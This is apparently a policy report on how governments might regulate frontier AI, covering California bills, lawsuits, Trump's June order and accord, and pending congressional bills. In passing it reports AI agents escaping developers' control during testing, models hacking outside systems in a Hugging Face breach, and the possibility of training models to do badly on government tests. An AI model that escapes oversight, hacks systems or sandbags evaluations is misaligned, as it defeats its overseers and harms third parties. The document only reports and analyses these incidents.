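Legislators could require companies to give vetted evaluators the kind of access METR had, and guarantee the evaluators' right to report what the company withheld. They could also protect researchers who test released models without an invitation, since a company can close their accounts or sue them. Companies earn a point on the Transparency Index for disclosing their policy on legal action against good-faith research. A statute could forbid such lawsuits, though it would have to define good faith carefully enough to exclude criminals posing as researchers.

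## Should governments legislate AI safety now, and how strong should the law be?

Among people who agree that disclosure has a mixed record, some want governments to demand more than documents from AI companies, while others would rely on existing law until someone knows which rules work. Californians debated most of these points in 2024 over SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

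### The fight over SB 1047

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. SB 53, which California passed instead, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

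Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, argued that the leading developers had already promised to test for these dangers and that SB 1047 would merely hold them to it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

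The best objection was about models that anyone can download. If an outsider spent less than $10 million retraining one, the original developer could still be responsible for the result. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that companies would share fewer models and that universities and small firms would suffer. Supporters could reply that a company with $100 million to spend on a model can afford to test how easily outsiders can remove its safeguards. That reply is fair for attacks the company can try in advance, but weaker for misuse nobody had thought of.

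In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop. He then had Li lead a working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) counted theory, experiments and the history of other industries as evidence, and did not advise legislators to wait for a disaster. The group argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. It also recalled that tobacco companies knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

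This reasoning supports transparency rules much more strongly than bans. Legislators need less evidence to make companies disclose what they know than to ban a product. Those disclosures may later justify a stronger law or show that none is needed.

### From existing law to a halt

President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The case for relying on existing law is that it already forbids hacking, fraud and the sale of defective products, whatever technology is involved. Legislators who write rules for today's models will probably get something wrong, and statutes are hard to repeal.

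Companies also respond to pressure without new statutes. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Because OpenAI announced the pause after Florida had gone to court, it is weak evidence that companies restrain themselves voluntarily.

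Newsom and the California working group prefer to start with transparency, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, wants outsiders to check companies' claims and founded an institute to promote audits of frontier AI. Illinois has adopted part of this approach, and the EU adds the power to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. Audits improve on plain disclosure because someone with access can catch a company that leaves out its doubts. But audits are hard to do because nobody has agreed on how to show that a frontier model is safe, whereas an accountant auditing a bank has detailed rules to apply.

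Sam Altman of OpenAI once supported going further, telling the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. The classic argument for requiring approval comes from medicine. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data. Her refusal spared most American families the birth defects that the drug caused in Europe.

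An AI model, however, can do harm before its developer releases it, whereas a drug can do little harm until someone takes it. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a rule requiring approval only at release would not have covered it. To cover such models, officials would have to approve training or internal use, which means supervising a laboratory's daily work.

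Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely mainly on liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for making developers pay for certain harms even if they were careful. A company that has to pay will look for the cheapest way to prevent the harm, and no official needs to know what that is. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of one is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $1 billion but the company's expected loss is only $100 million, so it will spend too little on prevention. To correct this, Weil would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face breach could reasonably be described as one of these.

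Others want to stop frontier development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a similar warning. Societies normally learn to make a technology safe from its accidents, and they can't do that if the first bad accident kills everybody. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Anyone who believes a number like that has a strong reason to support a halt, if it would work. A halt would have to hold in every country able to train such models, and people would lose whatever medicines and other benefits the models would have brought.

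Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, fall outside this scale. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by people and organisations rather than by what the models can do. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of treating progress in the models as the only thing that matters. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing bans on AI legal advice as an example.

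They prefer to rely on resilience, meaning a society that can withstand misuse and accidents. Its hospitals, for instance, could keep working through a cyberattack. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controls on a few developers can be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view a year and a half earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

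Resilience is valuable under almost any forecast, which makes it an attractive use of public money. But a hospital may need years to replace old software, while new models arrive every few months. Building resilience also requires knowing what the newest models can do, and developers usually find out first. Bommasani, a lead writer of California's 2025 report, can support both resilience and transparency from developers without contradiction.

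### China, cost and expertise

The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation partly because it fears falling behind China. Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins ‘super intelligence’, wins", as Sinha quotes him.

How much the competition argument counts against a rule depends on how the rule causes delay. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law makes every model wait two weeks for an outside test. If developers keep working on the next model during the test, each release comes two weeks late but the delays don't add up, so the lead shrinks only once, by about 8%. If they can't use the new model internally while they wait, the lead shrinks more, because models now help with the research and each delay slows work on the next model. A year-long halt in the United States alone would use up the whole lead. Competition is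 therefore a strong argument against a halt by one country, but a weak one against requiring developers to publish a framework or report an accident. Rules on protecting model weights from theft may even help the United States, since a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the models.

The best-documented estimates of compliance costs are for the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, informed the Commission's own estimate. For a system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It said a firm with €10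 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions. The €400,000 figure is for a firm that has to build a quality management system from nothing, while many firms already have one. CEPS also objected that only a minority of AI systems would count as high-risk, and that companies already do some of what the Act requires. Both estimates were made before the Act's final text.

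There is less evidence about costs for frontier models. METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Even if we assume a person costs $1 million a year, that is about $530,000, or 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which the American laws' heaviest duties begin. The review covered only one question, and this estimate leaves out the time of Anthropic's own staff, so a full audit could easily cost ten times as much. That would still be only about 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to those duties.

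Fixed costs do favour large firms, and privacy law provides evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15% after the EU's data protection regulation took effect. The market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its rivals. But that regulation applies to firms of every size, while the American frontier laws spare small developers most duties. This largely answers the objection about fixed costs, but it is open to Newsom's objection that a small model can be dangerous too.

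Critics are also right that most regulators know less about AI than the companies do. New York City's inspectors, for example, missed most of the possible violations of the city's hiring-software law that the state comptroller's staff later found. Governments can fix this by paying for expertise, as Britain has with its AI Security Institute. The objection applies more strongly to liability and lawsuits, which leave technical questions to judges and juries.

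### When waiting is the better choice

A rule is worth having if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The expected benefit is the probability of the harm, times its size, times the share the rule would prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reporting and audit law costs the industry $200 million a year, the chance of a major AI disaster in any year is 1%, the damage would be $100 billion, and the law would prevent 30% of it. Here the benefit is 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.3 = $300 million a year, which is more than the law costs, so legislators should act.

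| Estimate | Starting value | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the law | $200 million | Above $300 million |
| Chance of disaster in a year | 1% | Below 0.67% |
| Damage from a disaster | $100 billion | Below about $67 billion |
| Share the law prevents | 30% | Below 20% |

Nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI disaster is 1% or 0.5%, yet that difference reverses the answer to whether a law is worthwhile. The share of the risk that a law would prevent is nearly as uncertain, and the record of disclosure laws gives little reason to assume it is high.

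Delay can matter more than any of these. If new models bring $50 billion in benefits a year and the law holds them back by one week, the delay costs society about another $960 million. The law would then be a mistake even if it prevented every disaster, because the expected damage is only $1 billion a year and the law costs about $1.16 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the same law would prevent $3 billion of expected harm and be worth passing. People who disagree about licensing often do so because they have different estimates of how bad the worst case could be, even though they agree about the paperwork.

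Waiting may not produce the missing evidence either. Suppose legislators think the law is equally likely to prevent 10% or 50% of the harm, an average of 30%. If they try it for a year and learn that the share is 50%, they can keep a law that gains $300 million a year. If the share is 10%, they lose $100 million that year and repeal the law. This favours laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, though ending a law would not undo the damage if it had permanently driven a company or its researchers abroad.

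### What the companies want and what they spend

OpenAI fought SB 1047 and now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Claims Journal reports that after Florida asked for outside oversight of OpenAI's new models, a company spokesman said that governments have "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards" and that the rules should cover the whole industry. Google signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, though it said the code might slow European development, and it has helped to draft chatbot bills in several US states. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying it went far beyond the EU's AI Act. Swenson reports that some chief executives have also backed slowing development so that safety measures can catch up.

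The AI industry has funded two opposing networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its large donors.

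Anthropic is a major backer of Public First. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used on elections. Meta set up its own committees for state races in 2025. These positions match the companies' interests fairly well. A developer that already publishes safety reports loses little from a law that makes its rivals publish them too, while an investor in many young companies has more to lose.

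AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost, although Stan puts spending for him at about $15 million and against him at just over $8.1 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is very weak evidence of whether voters dislike regulation.

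After that race the networks became more careful. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general election race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

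### What people tell pollsters

Americans support AI safety rules by wide margins in many polls, but their support depends heavily on how the question is worded. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians about SB 1047. It told them the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions, and 59% supported it while 20% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, ran a poll that described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups and orders from "state bureaucrats". Only 28% supported that version and 46% opposed it. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll mainly measured reactions to its own description.

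National polls with more balanced wording still find large majorities for regulation. In spring 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough while 21% said too far.

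The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in autumn 2025 that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI shouldn't be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Many of them would presumably accept development if scientists solved the safety problem, so the finding isn't quite support for stopping work today.

These polls all predate the Hugging Face breach. None asked people to choose between an audit and a licence, so they are a poor guide to how strong a law should be. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Those votes are more recent than the polls and had consequences, but voters may have opposed data centres because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on safety frameworks.

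### Asking judges instead

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 ask judges to impose restrictions that no American legislature has enacted. Both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI after months of investigation. He opened a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI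 for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for a company its size. The total could be far higher if the court also counted every misleading statement to a customer. The court order matters more than the fine because it could impose specific precautions that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

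One of Bonta's complaints is that OpenAI removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. This practice is partly defensible, because nobody can measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. A sensible court order would address how well OpenAI isolates its tests and who monitors them, and the judge would need considerable technical help to write it.

Florida's pending motion asks for something closer to licensing, with OpenAI as the only company that needs a licence. The nonprofits go much further. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

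- building AI that improves itself
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Attorney General Bonta can sue without a loss of his own.

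The merits look harder. The same court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that judges can't use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The companies may argue that SB 53 permits frontier development as long as they disclose the risks. The nonprofits can answer that requiring a company to report a danger is not the same as allowing it, and they may well be right. But California appeals courts have also told judges to stay out of unfair competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and a freeze on five companies' research seems a clear example of such policy.

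Nuisance law has produced mixed results against whole industries. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, partly because it thought legislators should handle the problem. Unlike the paint case, which involved children who had already been poisoned, the nonprofits' argument relies heavily on a catastrophe that has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about suits of this kind. Bonta's case seems more likely to succeed because it concerns one company and an attack that took place.

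## What do the White House and Congress want?

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. It could set a rule for every developer in the country, whereas a judge in San Francisco can order one company to change how it tests its models. The Trump administration would rather make agreements with AI companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Meanwhile, members of both parties in Congress have drafted compulsory rules.

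Federal officials briefly had more power under President Biden. In October 2023 he issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

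The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". It also lists a July 2025 order that stops the federal government from using AI models with ideological biases, so the administration is evidently willing to set conditions on the AI it buys.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme for examining new models before release. It works in stages:

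1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days.
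4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model next, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

Most news reports described the 30 days as coming before public release. In the text, they come before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer.

All of this is voluntary for companies. The order does not compel them to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Because the text says "up to" 30 days, a developer could take part by giving the government access to its model for only a few hours. If officials found something alarming, they could ask for a delay but couldn't require one.

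The order does require federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions should help against a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank. They are less useful against a company whose agents escape from a test, because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

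The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. This is a little narrower than what Defense One (2026) reported, which was that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing on AI products. The actual wording leaves untouched any powers that agencies have under other laws. In practice the difference is small while Trump is president, but a later president who wanted to license models would not have to repeal a ban first.

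An earlier version asked for 90 days of access. Trump cancelled it in May, and Axios reports that he thought it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to the news site NOTUS, he did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry.

Having 30 days instead of 90 could matter a great deal for testing biological risks. In 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether language models helped novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus, and the laboratory phase took eight weeks. Officials could repeat that trial in 90 days but not in 30. The June order is about hacking, and most tests of hacking skill are much faster.

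Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum that followed four days later as a turn towards a more cautious, "custodial" stance. That is a fair description compared with January 2025, because officials now want to see dangerous models early, though they still depend on the companies to show them.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

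The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to the White House to review a draft of the testing framework. Fortune (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the text, so only a select group of companies would know the details.

Keeping part of it secret makes sense, because if the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign spies would learn what American officials worry about. But this reasoning applies only to the tests and perhaps the threshold. Publishing how long the government may keep a model, who may use it there, or what happens when a model does badly would not help hackers.

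Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scheme works. If a company released a dangerous model, nobody outside the group could tell whether it had ignored the framework, followed it, or never joined.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that some smaller developers are unhappy that they haven't been told the terms. A start-up that doesn't know the terms can't plan a release around them. It may also worry that larger rivals will get to know the officials who help choose trusted partners, since early access to a new model is worth money to the hospitals, banks and software firms that get it.

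### The accord and the new name

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. All the companies except xAI had signed President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, though Nvidia joined only in a second round in September 2023. Trump called the new document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

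The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks each company to have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
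- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people

The controls are supposed to work during training, so they would cover even a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. The board committee is a sensible idea too. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee with its own source of reports might have heard those warnings.

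But the accord has no penalty or enforcement mechanism, Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The reports go to the company's directors, and officials have no right to see them. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused the models. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which is the agency best placed to act on a broken promise because it can sue companies that deceive their customers. Even the commission would struggle to enforce the accord, which calls for outside evaluations without specifying how frequent or thorough they should be.

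The signatories disagree about what they signed. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Basu notes that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter federal system. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

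On the same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order governs what agencies write and places no duty on developers. It can't change the wording of existing statutes, so Trump asked Congress to adopt the term by law. Doing so could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and a bill to ban such AI could be read as a ban on mail-sorting software.

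On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A group like this can make agencies work together, but announcing it doesn't give it new legal power over companies.

Companies may still find these requests hard to refuse. The federal government buys a lot of AI, decides which technology can be exported, and can make it harder for a firm the president dislikes to do business. This pressure can get results quickly, but it depends on what one president wants, and a company can't appeal against it as it could against a formal order.

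### What members of Congress have proposed

The most developed bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. It started as part of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It has five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

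The bill resembles the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers of frontier models would have to publish model cards (short descriptions of a model and its test results), manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. The duties would grow with the size of the developer. Franklin said the bill was aimed at only a handful of companies. The bill would replace differing state rules with national standards.

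Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed stricter rules in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. The department could demand a model's code, weights and training data. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

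In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third approach. They had published no text by mid-September, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the terms at that point, based on Reuters' conversations with Senate aides and others. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

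| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | House bill, July 2026 | Senate bill, September 2025 | Terms reported in September 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the most advanced models, such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who tests or checks | Developers, then independent auditors | Energy Department | In dispute |
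| What the government receives | Reports of serious safety incidents | Test results, and code, weights and data on request | Undecided |
| Can officials stop a release? | Not among the duties that Ripon Advance lists | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | Yes, for some models, but how far is undecided |

The senators mainly disagree about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar says any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The Commerce Department is one candidate, since it already has AI safety researchers and has long dealt with the industry. The Energy Department has scientists who can handle weapons secrets, so it could test a model's knowledge of nuclear design without publishing the right answers. Private auditors could start sooner and hire more easily, but companies would pay them and could choose lenient ones.

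### A model that fails a biology test

An example makes these differences easier to see. Suppose a company called Alder has $5 billion in annual revenue and trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Before release, it asks 200 people with no training in virology to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and half use only a search engine. Experts judge that 40 of the 100 people who used the model wrote a workable plan, compared with 10 of the 100 who used only a search engine.

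Under Alder's own policy, a model is dangerous if it doubles a novice's chances, and this one has quadrupled them. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, decides this is enough, and plans to release it in three weeks. The model is mediocre at hacking.

Under the June order, federal officials might never hear about the test. The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so Alder's model would not be a covered frontier model. If the model were good enough at hacking to qualify, Alder could voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and the government's experts could presumably test its biology capabilities as well. They could then tell Alder what they found, but Alder would decide whether to act on it. Only the companies and officials who have read the August framework know whether it adds anything for biology.

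If Alder had signed the September accord, its internal controls should have caught the problem, since biosecurity is on the list. An outside evaluator might also question whether the refusals were strong enough. The board committee would get the reports and could delay the release. Officials could only phone Alder's chief executive, though a call from the White House might well be enough.

The strongest legal threat today would come from California. The state could seek a fine of up to $1 million if Alder released a dangerous model that its published framework had promised to hold back.

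The FRONTIER Act would make it much harder for Alder to keep the result secret. The company would have to assess the catastrophic risk under its own framework and publish a model card, and an auditor could later ask why it released the model. But if the final law contained only the duties its sponsors have described, Alder could disclose everything and still release the model. A failed test probably doesn't count as an incident, so the duty to report incidents would begin only after something had gone wrong.

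Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run its own test, and Alder could not refuse. If it released the model without taking part, the minimum fine of $1 million a day would come to about 7% of its revenue, which should be enough to make almost any company cooperate. As introduced, the bill requires a developer to take the test but not to pass it, so Alder could do badly and still release the model the next day. The testing programme would also have to send Congress proposals for stronger oversight, so the sponsors may have meant the tests as a first step.

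Only the Senate negotiators' terms would let officials stop Alder directly. The company could then sue, and a judge would have to decide whether a plan on paper is good evidence that a novice could make a virus in a laboratory. Perhaps half of the 40 would fail at the first difficult step. The judge would also have to assess how easily a determined user could get past the refusals. The power to block would have little effect if Alder could release the model during the case. If the model had to stay off the market, a lawsuit lasting eight months would amount to a ban, because Alder's rivals would have newer models by then.

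The duty of care would matter later, if someone used the model in an attack. Its failed test would then be strong evidence against Alder. A company that expects its tests to be used in court may prefer to run easier ones, or none. A duty of care therefore works better if the law also specifies which tests a developer must run, or allows someone else to run them.

All of this assumes that Alder keeps the model on its own computers. If Alder published the weights, an audit or a fine after release would do little, so the case for letting officials intervene before release is strongest for downloadable models.

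### Disagreements within each party

Republicans disagree about whether there should be a federal law at all. Trump continues to oppose one, according to Duball, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that consensus was "elusive". He also said that fast progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. This is a fair warning about detailed rules, though the same argument could be made every year.

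Some other Republicans want more oversight of AI than the president does. Hawley supported the June order and told Roll Call (2026) that he would "go farther" by making reporting and monitoring mandatory. Gizmodo reports that Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to the president before he signed the order. They urged him to sign it and called for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Sacks, also a Republican, thought the May version went too far.

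Cruz has moved the furthest. In September 2025 he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years. A year later he was negotiating a law that could keep their models off the market. He says the talks concern catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which suggests he still wants few rules for everything else. He also cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, to concentrate on child safety.

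Most Democrats who have spoken on frontier AI want binding rules, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be and what to give up for them. Don Beyer of Virginia, who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus in Congress, criticised the June order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Trahan put her name to a Republican's bill based on disclosure and audits. Blumenthal wants the government to do the testing. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow the whole industry, including developers whose models had passed every test.

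The disagreements therefore don't follow party lines. On mandatory testing, Hawley is closer to Blumenthal than to Sacks, and Obernolte and Trahan agree with each other on more than either does with Sanders. A law on frontier models could probably attract votes from both parties, but the divisions within each party make it hard for any leader to promise enough votes to pass it.

### What the midterms change

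Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Smith also links the election result to the roughly $2.5 trillion that technology shares lost in the days afterward, though share prices can fall for many reasons at once.

The first effect is that H.R. 9925 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse on 3 January if Congress hasn't passed them, and their sponsors will have to start again. In December 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney proposed an office to check that frontier developers had safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before releasing a model. Their bill lapsed too, a couple of weeks later, when that Congress ended.

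Democrats will also take control of the agenda. Thune will no longer decide what the Senate votes on, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who proposed her own AI framework in October, would normally replace him. Trahan, who will be in the House majority, proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, so the bill's July text is a poor guide to what a Democratic House would pass.

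Democrats can use congressional committees to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, without Trump's agreement. A committee could demand Alder's test results, or the August framework from the companies that have it. A company that refused could face prosecution for contempt, although Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring the case. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies. A committee can't order a company to delay a model, and its inquiries can be slow and theatrical, but those inquiries could produce much of the evidence that legislators say they lack.

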